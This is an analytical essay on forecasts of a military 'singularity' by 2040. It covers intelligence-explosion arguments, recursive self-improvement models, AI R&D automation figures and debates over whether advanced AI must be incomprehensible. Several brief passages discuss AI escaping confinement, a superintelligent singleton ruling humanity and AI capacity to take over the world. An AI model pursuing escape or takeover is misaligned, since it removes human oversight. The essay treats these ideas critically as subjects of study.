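# Predictions of incomprehensible machines and digital warfare by 2040: the evidence and assumptions behind them

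## What is being predicted, and by whom

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict. Mathematicians developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized it. Since about 2016, some military writers have applied it to war. They expect AI systems to take over most of the perceiving, judging and planning in a conflict, which the military calls synthetic cognition. They also expect commanders to become unable to follow what those systems do. Such forecasts often give the date 2040, but the writers predict different events on different timetables, and some expect the radical changes well after 2040 or give no date for them.

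### The idea and its first dates

The word "singularity" goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. In his memoir of his friend, *John von Neumann, 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled that they talked about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could no longer go on in the way people were used to. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers sometimes print it as von Neumann's own. It appears in a passage about von Neumann's habits and opinions, and it doesn't date the conversation, mention thinking machines or give a year for the singularity.

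The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the thinking machine to these predictions. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a chapter often cited as 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

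In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. An acquaintance had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady growth of computer hardware. He allowed for four routes, of which only the first, a computer becoming superhumanly intelligent, is AI in the usual sense. In the others, a large network might become so, or people might through close links with computers or through biology.

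Vinge called the event a singularity because he thought prediction would fail beyond it, where "our models must be discarded". He was also a novelist, and had seen novelists who extrapolated carefully keep arriving at a future they could not describe. He read Ulam's sentence as a remark about ordinary technical progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He also described how the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most of his contemporaries believed, the computers of his day might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain, and hardware progress would level off before any machine "woke up".

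Kurzweil's dates are 2029 and 2045. He told Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and would be able to do anything a human can do. When a WNYC Studios presenter cited 2045 as his year of the singularity, he began his explanation with a different milestone for 2029, when researchers would finish reverse-engineering the human brain. His underlying argument is that information technology doubles in power roughly every year. He also expects people to merge with their machines, as reflected in the subtitle of his book *The Singularity is Nearer*, "When We Merge with AI". On that account, only people who do not merge might face an incomprehensible mind from the outside.

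Good's century ended without his machine, and Vinge's window has about four years to run. None of the four men named 2040.

### How military writers took it up

In March 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, published an article on the website China Military Online about AI changing the rules of war. He expected the tempo of combat to rise until it reached a "singularity", where the human brain can no longer cope and people must give up most decisions to intelligent machines. Elsa Kania brought the idea into English-language debate in *Battlefield Singularity*, her 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *The Singularity Warfare* (2025), Ridvan Bariiev quotes the passage and misattributes it to the Chinese defence ministry, though his footnote names Chen. An article by one member of an army college is much weaker evidence of the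 Chinese government's intentions than a ministry statement would be.

Chen borrows the term "singularity" from Vinge, but his version requires only that machines be faster than people, not more intelligent as in Vinge's. He predicts that people would "mostly observe and occasionally intervene". That fits poorly with his premise, because a supervisor who cannot keep up with the fighting is badly placed to judge when to intervene.

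The retired US Marine general John Allen and the technologist Amir Husain gave the name hyperwar to a similar prospect, a conflict in which machines make almost all decisions, too fast for people to follow. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, describes a battlefield-wide version in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, in which swarms of drones and robots act together under AI direction and overload the defenders' minds. Bariiev presents Scharre as a theorist of the coming singularity, but in the passage Bariiev quotes, Scharre calls the development "likely decades away, if at all".

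Bariiev's own proposal is the most sweeping. By "Singularity Warfare" he means a constantly changing form of war in which every domain, from space and sea to the human mind, merges into one. A side wins by keeping its own "coherence" while breaking the enemy's. Coherence is a state in which every person, robot and computer in a side's network responds at once to a change in any other. He takes the vocabulary from quantum physics but does not turn the analogy into a mechanism or a measurable quantity. He concedes that his argument is weak on warfare itself and says he wants to open a discussion. He thinks the new form may originate in the war in Ukraine, but that it is too early to expect it to take over "in this decade or so".

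### Zweibelson's loop, and his dates

Ben Zweibelson, an American military theorist, makes the fullest argument that war will become incomprehensible, in three articles published by Marine Corps University Press. He starts from terms that armed forces already use to describe a person's place in a machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

With a human in the loop, a person approves each significant action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene, or it pauses when it meets a case that its designers reserved for people. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) gives the example of a defence system that fires at incoming rockets by itself but waits for an operator when it detects something as large as an aircraft. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part in the decision. Zweibelson finds all three arrangements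 in use, with the first by far the most common.

He then adds two positions. The first is "behind the loop", which he prefers to "out of the loop" because he sees people as still present but trailing events. His civilian example is Twitter, which in 2022 carried more than 500 million messages a day. No staff of reviewers could read them all, so automated filters removed spam and fake accounts, and human quality control checked the results afterwards. The second is "under the loop", where a single authority makes every important decision for civilisation and ordinary people are its wards or subjects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an authority a singleton. Zweibelson imagines that it could be either an AI system that far exceeds human intelligence or enhanced humans who have become something other than human.

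The step from "behind the loop" to "under the loop" is much larger than the steps before it. "In", "on" and "behind the loop" describe how an armed force sets up one weapon or command post, and a single army can use all three on the same day, whereas "under the loop" describes who governs the world. Nothing in the experience of missile defence shows that the first three arrangements lead to the fourth, and Zweibelson calls his work a "thought piece" meant to provoke discussion of the far future.

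He is fairly specific about when. The table gives the periods that appear in the article.

| Period | What Zweibelson places there |
|---|---|
| The "next decade or two" from 2023 | Human operators still dominate decisions on the battlefield, though AI takes over in more situations than before |
| 2030 to somewhere in 2050–70 | People still understand the decision loops they share with machines, and differ over whether they want to take part |
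| 2040–80 | People slide from understanding those loops to not understanding them |
| "2050–90 warfare?" | A singleton or a transhuman entity becomes the whole loop |
| 2075–2100 | Superintelligent entities rule over, or protect, unmodified people |

Zweibelson expects people to be making most of the decisions a decade or two from 2023, or until about 2033 to 2043, so he is a poor source for the claim that there will be a war of machines by 2040. In his scheme, 2040 is the earliest year in which understanding starts to decline, at the start of a forty-year span, and he puts a question mark after "2050–90".

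His confidence also varies. He writes that general AI, able to match people at any task, is "decades away, if ever possible". Later he suggests that the only uncertainty may be when these trends arrive in warfare, and then that the worst case could be half a century or several centuries away. His ranges beginning in 2040 and 2075 are his reading of expert-survey results that Bostrom reported, so his article adds no independent evidence about timing.

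### War by machine minds and war against human minds

A second line of military writing, on cognitive warfare, gets confused with the writing on hyperwar because both describe minds as the future battlefield. Cognitive warfare is hostile action against human minds, meant to change how people perceive, reason and decide, whereas in hyperwar machine minds are the combatants. NATO sponsored a body of work on cognitive warfare that grew out of a paper called *Warfighting 2040*, and the year in that title adds to the confusion.

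Autonomous machines and campaigns to influence people's minds can each exist without the other. Zweibelson's account of the fall of Kabul in 2021 describes a campaign of influence that used hardly any machinery. For years the Taliban worked on members of the Afghan security forces through phone calls, text messages, social media and personal visits, until resistance collapsed faster than Western advisers had thought possible. A defence system that shoots down rockets, by contrast, operates autonomously but isn't used to persuade anyone.

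The two overlap when an AI system does the persuading. Zweibelson asks what would happen if one system could hold convincing conversations with millions of people at once, each adapted to its listener. That would be machine cognition used as a weapon against human cognition. Even then, the two halves need different evidence. Experiments on persuasion can test whether a machine can change people's minds, while wargames and real operations can test whether it can run a campaign. A good result in one is little evidence for the other. Bariiev treats them as a single trend when he writes that the human mind, or its artificial counterpart, will replace hardware as the dominant force in war.

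### Four claims in one

The prediction that "by 2040, war will be a contest of machines beyond human understanding" contains four claims: that machines will surpass people, that people will be unable to understand them, that machines will do most of the deciding and fighting, and that all this will have happened by 2040.

A machine can surpass people and remain easy to understand. Systems that trace a mortar round back to its firing point work faster than any gunner, but they use calculations that gunners know how to do. They are narrow AI, which excels at one task under fixed conditions. Good and Vinge had in mind a machine that surpasses people in all areas, and narrow successes, however many, don't by themselves produce one.

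A machine can also be less capable than its makers and still be incomprehensible to them. Zweibelson observes that in machine learning, where a program infers its own rules from data, programmers soon cannot track what the program has learned. He also says that the same generation of systems is fragile and fails when conditions change.

The claim about fighting depends on what people choose to delegate. An army under pressure might let a mediocre machine make lethal decisions because it is quick and cheap, while another might refuse to let even a brilliant machine fire. Zweibelson reports fierce resistance in military culture to giving up important decisions. But Vinge argued in 1993, and Scharre and Bariiev repeat, that every advance in automation gives such an advantage that abstaining only ensures a rival gets it first. That is a reason to expect delegation to grow, but it does not establish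 how far it will go or that the machines will be either superior or incomprehensible.

The prediction requires all three developments to happen by 2040, so evidence that one of them is likely is far from enough to show that all three are. The probability that several things all happen can never be higher than the probability of the least likely one, and it is usually lower. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three has a 60 per cent chance by 2040. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. If they always happen together or not at all, it is 60 per cent. The actual probability would presumably be between these figures, since better machines would make delegation more tempting.

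### What "beyond understanding" can mean

Writers mean different kinds of things when they say that machines will be beyond human understanding, so this claim needs to be divided further. Some weapons already fit the mildest sense, but nobody has built a machine that fits the strongest sense or shown that one is possible.

A process is too fast to follow when a person could understand every step but not in time to affect the result. In *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), the first part of the same study, Zweibelson describes AI that works out the path and origin of a mortar round so that return fire follows within seconds. An officer can go through the calculation the next morning and understand it. Chen's singularity and hyperwar are mostly claims of this kind. Bariiev's claim is too, since he thinks people will be able to comprehend the new warfare but not process events as fast as the machines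 do. A good record helps people understand events afterwards, but it doesn't help them control events at the time. Speed alone can be dangerous. Vinge doubted that anyone could confine a human-level mind running at a higher rate, which he called "weak superhumanity". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do.

Other systems are too complex to trace. Their parts can be inspected, but there are so many, interacting in such complicated ways, that nobody can say which of them produced a given result. Zweibelson quotes the Australian analyst Peter Layton, who says it is difficult to know "what data associations the learning algorithm is actually making". A program that learns to spot tanks in photographs might be responding to the tank or to the mud that tanks are usually photographed in, and a person reading a list of its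 internal numbers could not tell which. This is called opacity, and interpretability research tries to reduce it by examining a model's internal computations. Having more time makes these systems a little easier to understand, but better tools help more.

A third possibility is that a machine reasons in concepts people lack. Zweibelson (2024), in *War Becoming Phantasmal*, gives a historical example, though he uses it to make a different point. Nobody had a concept of time zones until steam power made one necessary. A merchant from 1700 would have been puzzled by a traveller who changed his watch at a border, but someone with a globe could have explained it to him in an afternoon. In the military version, an AI system develops its own theory of war, built on ideas no strategist has had. Zweibelson asks whether human minds could fully appreciate such a theory if it required intelligence beyond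 human limits, "or merely nonhuman thinking". These two cases are very different, because people can learn an unfamiliar concept if someone, or some machine, can teach it to them.

In the remaining case, no amount of time, explanation or training would let a human mind understand the machine. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog life, would produce a single human insight. He called a mind that is above people in this way "strong superhumanity", and thought most speculation about superintelligence pictured only a faster human. Zweibelson makes the same claim about a superintelligent singleton, which he thinks would conceive of things on a level "incomprehensible and alien to even the smartest humans". He supports this with a line from a comic-book character who ranks the world's smartest man with its smartest termite, and he puts such entities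 "decades if not centuries away". Both men argue by analogy with animals. But people can extend their minds with writing, mathematics and computers, and the analogy leaves open whether any possible machine could be as far beyond them as they are beyond dogs and termites.

Even a mind of that kind might be partly predictable. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* uses the animal analogy to argue this. Animals cannot follow human thought, yet some can model human behaviour well enough to survive, often at people's expense. People might likewise understand some aspects of what a far superior intelligence does, even if they cannot follow most of its thinking. Knowing roughly what an opposing system will do next would be very useful to a commander, even one who could never work out why.

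## Theoretical arguments: runaway improvement and limits of human understanding

Theoretical arguments address two of the claims in the 2040 prediction, that machines will surpass people and that people will be unable to understand them. The main argument for the first is Good's intelligence explosion. For the second, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that some machines must be opaque to people. Neither argument shows when these things would happen.

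### The argument, premise by premise

Good made his case in a few sentences, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out as premises and a conclusion, so that a critic has to say which premise fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each premise, and so the conclusion that there will be AI++, holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention.

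Chalmers offers two arguments that human-level AI will come. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should do it faster. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that computation could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require a conventional computer, because if the brain relies on some unusual physical process, engineers could build machines that use it too. He measures intelligence entirely by what a system does, to avoid disputes about consciousness.

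He accepts the whole argument but allows far more time than most advocates do. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by 2040, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100. That opinion predates the language models of the 2020s, so it is now weak evidence about 2040.

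Whether human-level AI leads to more intelligent AI depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Copying a brain isn't extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. An opponent of this argument would have to hold that humans happen to be at a limit, either of intelligence itself or of what people can build. Chalmers finds this implausible but doesn't claim to have ruled it out.

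Critics attack the last premise most. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by some amount, it can build a system that exceeds it by at least as much, and that system can build another, until the result is superintelligence. Every step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He names this thesis as the most promising place to resist the argument. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent and so on, an endless series of better machines would end up only about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designer.

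### What makes growth run away

The dispute over proportionality fits into one equation:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the capability of AI systems, dI/dt is how fast it rises, c is a constant that sets the pace, and k measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. When k is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When k is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When k is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and capability in the equation becomes infinite after a finite time.

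Each doubling takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, the total time is 12 + 9.6 + 7.68 and so on, which approaches but never exceeds 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. If each takes 120 per cent as long, the total grows without limit.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | k | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Doublings completed in 14 years |
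|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent as long | 1.32 | 54 months | No limit: the equation diverges at month 60 |
| Equally long | 1 | 120 months | 14 |
| 120 per cent as long | 0.74 | 312 months | 7 |

The slowing case still produces seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, in the fourteen years to 2040. A true explosion, by contrast, could come too late for that date. If the first doubling took ten years and each later one took 80 per cent as long as the one before, the total time would converge on fifty years, and only one doubling would be complete by 2040. So k is a poor guide to what machines can do in a given year unless the starting pace is also known. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a "reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections, which is above 1 when improvements compound from one development cycle to the next.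 The number can rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid without it doing so.

Advocates have often assumed values of k well above 1. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months, and becomes infinite four years after machines match people. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 and later marked the essay obsolete. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

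The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that such growth would have to continue across many orders of magnitude, and that a fast start is no evidence that it will. A 1960 model fitted to the accelerating growth of the world's population projected that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed instead. Thorstad therefore places the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion. His other arguments give reasons to expect k to fall as AI systems improve.

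### Whether ideas run out faster than machines improve

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. The US drug regulator approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Even in computer chips, where the number of transistors doubled about every two years for decades, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry sustained the doubling by spending vastly more on research. Thorstad argues that giving the work to machines won't help, because the difficulty lies in the problem and any sensible researcher, human or machine, takes the easy discoveries first.

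By comparison, Chalmers offers little support for proportionality. He points out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so the example is evidence about design ability more than about intelligence.

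However, falling research productivity is not enough to establish the value of k. The chip industry had to recruit its extra researchers from outside, but in an intelligence explosion, better software would let a company run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the chips it already has. Progress accelerates if a given percentage improvement in software leads to a larger percentage improvement in what the AI researchers then produce, and slows if it leads to a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle". Ideas can get harder to find in both cases, so the drug and chip figures are compatible with either.

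Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) make the strongest case for "foom" in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They assume that AI systems can do all the work of AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. From historical estimates of how much research effort it took to make software more efficient, they argue that the feedback from AI improving AI could plausibly outrun diminishing returns. Their argument applies only after full automation. The estimates are also uncertain because researchers had more computing power almost every year, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of their ideas from the effect of the extra computing power.

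Models that quantify the explosion are less reliable. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later Forethought study, complained that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. The reader worried that the formal presentation would make the guesses look like evidence. That warning seems fair, but it applies equally to anyone who claims to know that k is below 1.

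### Chips and experiments

AI researchers also run experiments, which take computing power and time. Drawing on the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, Thorstad argues that the parts of a process that nobody can speed up limit how fast the whole can run. If nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. New chips also need mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

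A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has built this objection into a formal model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human labour, data, and computing power (for training, experiments and running AI researchers) as inputs that could become scarce. Computing power for experiments is a serious candidate, since by one estimate the paper cites, OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other preparatory work, and 10 per cent on the final training of its models.

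Their model also shows how an explosion could begin and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes a million times more efficient, total efficiency only doubles. Capability might accelerate for a while as AI improves the first process, until the second accounts for most of the computing power used. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of training more than others. If so, k isn't constant, and a value above 1 in one year would not guarantee a value above 1 the next.

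Eth and Davidson accept that experiments and training runs take time but think that AI researchers could find ways around both. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower way around the shortage of chips, in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys more chips and data, and these produce better AI. Companies are already doing this. Because this loop depends on construction and manufacturing, it would probably produce growth over years, and it offers little support for the explosive improvement within days or weeks that some advocates describe. How far AI labour can substitute for experiments remains unknown. Cunningham and colleagues discuss one attempt to measure this, which used changes in relative prices and was inconclusive.

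### Whether there is one thing to improve

These arguments all treat intelligence as a quantity that can double. Some critics deny that intelligence is a single property, or that people can compare it across humans and machines. Thorstad calls these concerns well taken, but he accepts the concept for the sake of argument and focuses on growth rates.

Chalmers replies that the argument does not need the concept of intelligence. It needs only a capacity G that improves the ability to create systems with more G, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. G might be programming ability, and H some kind of reasoning. If G explodes, so does H. This version of the argument requires showing the connection between G and H separately for each H. Chalmers includes the capacities to create weapons and to take over the world among those people care about, and he says that whether each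 of them rises with a self-amplifying capacity is a substantive question.

Cunningham and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction from economics. They call capabilities "narrow" if they help improve algorithms and "broad" if they raise economic output. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI requires only the narrow ones. AI might therefore become extremely good at tasks where a computer can check the answer at once, such as making code run faster, while improving much more slowly at work where feedback is scarce or late. Commanding an army is work of that kind, because wars are rare, no two are alike, and a commander may never learn whether another plan would have done better. Even if AI research did accelerate explosively, a forecast about generalship would need a further argument.

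Disagreement about how to measure intelligence also weakens one of Thorstad's own arguments. He cites work finding that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, and infers that intelligence grows far more slowly than computing power. But the Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Progress on another measure, METR's time horizon, has itself been exponential. The time horizon is the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate. Chalmers had noted that rescaling a measure can make the argument for an intelligence explosion succeed or fail. He asks only that the measure agree reasonably well with ordinary judgements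 of intelligence, which leaves room for a lot of disagreement.

### How strong the loop is in 2026

Researchers can now try to measure the feedback directly. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, two effects add up to something equivalent to k. The first is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, which in most industries is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The second is that better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more algorithms. The strength of this second effect is the product of its two steps, so weakness in either one reduces it. If the two effects sum to more than 1, progress accelerates even when the number of people and chips stays the same.

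To estimate it, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI models. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on the index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents came into use is about 9 per cent, and they think the figure has been rising.

The gap between 9 and 15 is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Estimates of one input, the speed of algorithmic improvement, range from about threefold to tenfold a year even among studies that the paper cites side by side. The model is logarithmic, so tenfold counts as roughly twice as fast as threefold, and an error of that size in a single input could close the gap. The paper found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers. The 9 per cent figure comes from reports of how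 much AI helps engineers. In a note on METR (2026)'s website, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Most of the other evidence comes from the AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people first wrote all the code, then used chatbots for short snippets, and now use agents that write whole files. Anthropic says its AI model, Claude, wrote 80 per cent of the company's code in May 2026, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of its coding agent. A chart in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows Anthropic's code output per person rising to eight times its earlier level. According to the R&D Automation Index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and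 development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

All of these figures are self-reported, and none of them measures acceleration. A company could have AI write nearly all its code and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish. If coding took 40 per cent of the time in a research project and then took no time at all, the project would go about 1.7 times as fast. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model it released in September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. This finding is more relevant, but it is also self-reported. A company has commercial reasons to advertise what its product can do and regulatory reasons to play down its dangers, so it is at least notable that Anthropic published both the steep index and the negative finding.

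METR ran an outside test using a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. With help from two of the most active contributors, METR estimated that each 1 per cent of speedup took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimized version of the training code from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, but the models made only small contributions.

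The result fits a common observation that AI can contribute to frontier research by itself but only picks the low-hanging fruit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports this observation and compares an AI agent to a robot helping with an apple harvest. A robot that reaches only the lower branches will strip them quickly, and then the people on ladders set the pace again. A series of taller robots could keep speeding up the harvest, and AI companies are trying to build the equivalent. The available measurements suggest that the feedback loop exists and is strengthening, but is probably not yet self-sustaining.

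Headlines about "recursive self-improvement" are a poor guide because people use the term to mean very different things. METR notes that some writers apply it to any use of AI to improve AI, which has already happened, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for faster-than-exponential growth.

### Whether advanced AI must be incomprehensible

Even if Chalmers's argument is sound, the claim that people could not understand AI++ needs separate arguments. He defines AI++ by its behaviour and uses a comparison with a mouse to specify how far its intelligence must exceed that of humans. None of his premises concerns what people could learn about how the machine works.

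The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined the standard terms in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about it that is relevant to knowing its results. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of this. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which have too many steps, carried out too quickly, for anyone to check.

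His argument covers two of the four senses of "beyond understanding": machines too fast to follow and machines too complex to trace. The term "essentially opaque" does not cover the strongest sense, a mind that no human could ever grasp. A program that adds up a trillion numbers is essentially opaque to any human, since nobody lives long enough to check each addition, but a child can understand what it does. The definition also does not cover alien concepts, because a short calculation using an unfamiliar idea might be fully open to inspection and still baffle everyone who reads it.

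In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues that for some decisions of an advanced AI system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. The only fully accurate account of what a large model did is the model itself, with its billions of internal numbers, and anything short enough for a person to read must leave something out. He also argues that people would fail to understand some fully accurate explanations even if a machine produced them, much as a small child cannot follow an adult's reasons.

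Yampolskiy's step about accuracy is sound, but it establishes only the second sense, complexity that people cannot trace in full. By the standard of complete accuracy, no one can explain why a general ordered a retreat, because a full account would include the state of every cell in the general's brain. Historians still explain retreats by picking out the few facts that made the difference. Yampolskiy's comparison with a child is meant to support the third and fourth senses, but it is an analogy, like Vinge's dog. Children also grow up and learn the concepts, so the comparison illustrates unfamiliar ideas better than permanently unreachable ones. His conclusion also covers only some decisions, which may not be the ones that matter in a war.

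The main reply to both authors is that people already have methods for managing systems that nobody understands in full detail. One is abstraction, which lets an engineer predict the pressure in a boiler from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. The largest chips of 2022 had 114 billion transistors, by Thorstad's figures. No designer could list them all, but designers understand such a chip as blocks made of smaller blocks, each with a known function. Tools also help by searching a system for the parts that matter to a particular result.

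Checked proofs provide the strongest assurance, because they can let people trust an answer without understanding how it was found. A machine might find a mathematical proof thousands of pages long by methods no one can follow. If a small, well-understood program verifies every step, people need to understand only the checker and the statement of the theorem. The same technique can prove that a control program will never issue a certain command, even if no one understands the process that wrote it.

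These replies are strong against the argument from complexity, but they have limits. Engineers designed chips in layers that people could understand, whereas training leaves a neural network with whatever structure happens to work. Only laboratory research can show how much of that structure people can recover. Proof also requires a precise statement. "This system will not fire outside the marked area" might qualify if the map and sensors are reliable, but a prediction that an offensive will bring the enemy to negotiate never will.

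When a machine is hard to understand because it acts too fast, the replies help only before and after the event, when officers can test the system, set limits on it and study its records. Whether people could learn a machine's alien concepts depends largely on whether it has any reason to teach them. A person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of any computer program by hand, so people can in principle follow each step of a machine's reasoning. They might still not grasp the point of the whole, and neither side has shown whether some points must always escape a human mind.

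### Forecasting beyond the point where forecasts fail

Chalmers cites a taxonomy by Yudkowsky that separates three ideas behind the word "singularity". The first, associated with Kurzweil, is accelerating change that people can extrapolate. The second, associated with Vinge, is a horizon beyond which people cannot predict events. The third is Good's intelligence explosion. The first two conflict, because someone who accepts Vinge's horizon cannot consistently extrapolate Kurzweil's trends beyond it.

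Predictions of war after the singularity often describe the behavior of machines that are supposed to be incomprehensible. Zweibelson describes superintelligent entities that even the smartest people could not understand, yet his timetable has them ruling over or protecting ordinary humans. If people cannot understand these entities' reasons, it is hard to see how he could know that they would want to do either, or that they would fight wars at all.

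An observer can sometimes predict the outcome of a contest without being able to predict the moves that lead to it. A weak chess player cannot predict the next move of a far stronger program, since anyone who could would play as well as the program does. The player can still predict the result, because the rules of chess are fixed and the program's aim is known. By the same reasoning, a writer could predict that an army with far better machine planners would usually beat one without them, provided that both were trying to win a war of a recognizable kind. This reasoning does not show how the army would win, so it cannot support a description of swarms, merged domains or battles for "coherence".

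Physical limits also rule out some futures. However intelligent the planner, aircraft will need fuel, signals will travel no faster than light, and factories will take time to build. But these limits don't determine which of the remaining futures will happen, so anyone who wants to describe the fighting of 2040 in detail has to argue from weapons, institutions and trends that people can observe now.

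## Extrapolated trends and what they imply for 2040

The theoretical arguments don't establish the pace of change, so forecasters need another basis for a date. They usually extrapolate by plotting some measure of progress against time, fitting a curve, and extending it to the year when it crosses a level that seems important. The date depends mostly on which measure they plot and which level they choose.

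### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil set out his law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and a 2001 essay. He started from Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, and extended the trend back to machines older than the chip by plotting how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money would buy. He argued that whenever one technology neared its limits, people invented another that continued the trend. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, though no one can check this because "progress" has no unit of measurement.

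His hardware forecasts are easier to examine. In 1999 he expected $4,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain in 2019, and $1,000 to buy that of 1,000 brains in 2029. That would be a 4,000-fold increase in computing power per dollar in ten years, or a doubling every ten months. If it doubled every two years instead, the same increase would take 24 years, until 2043.

The estimate of the brain's computing power matters as much as the growth rate. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, and Vinge thought the usual estimates might be far too low. If the true figure were 1,000 times Kurzweil's, his milestones would come ten doublings later, which is a little over eight years at his pace or twenty years if computing power doubled every two years.

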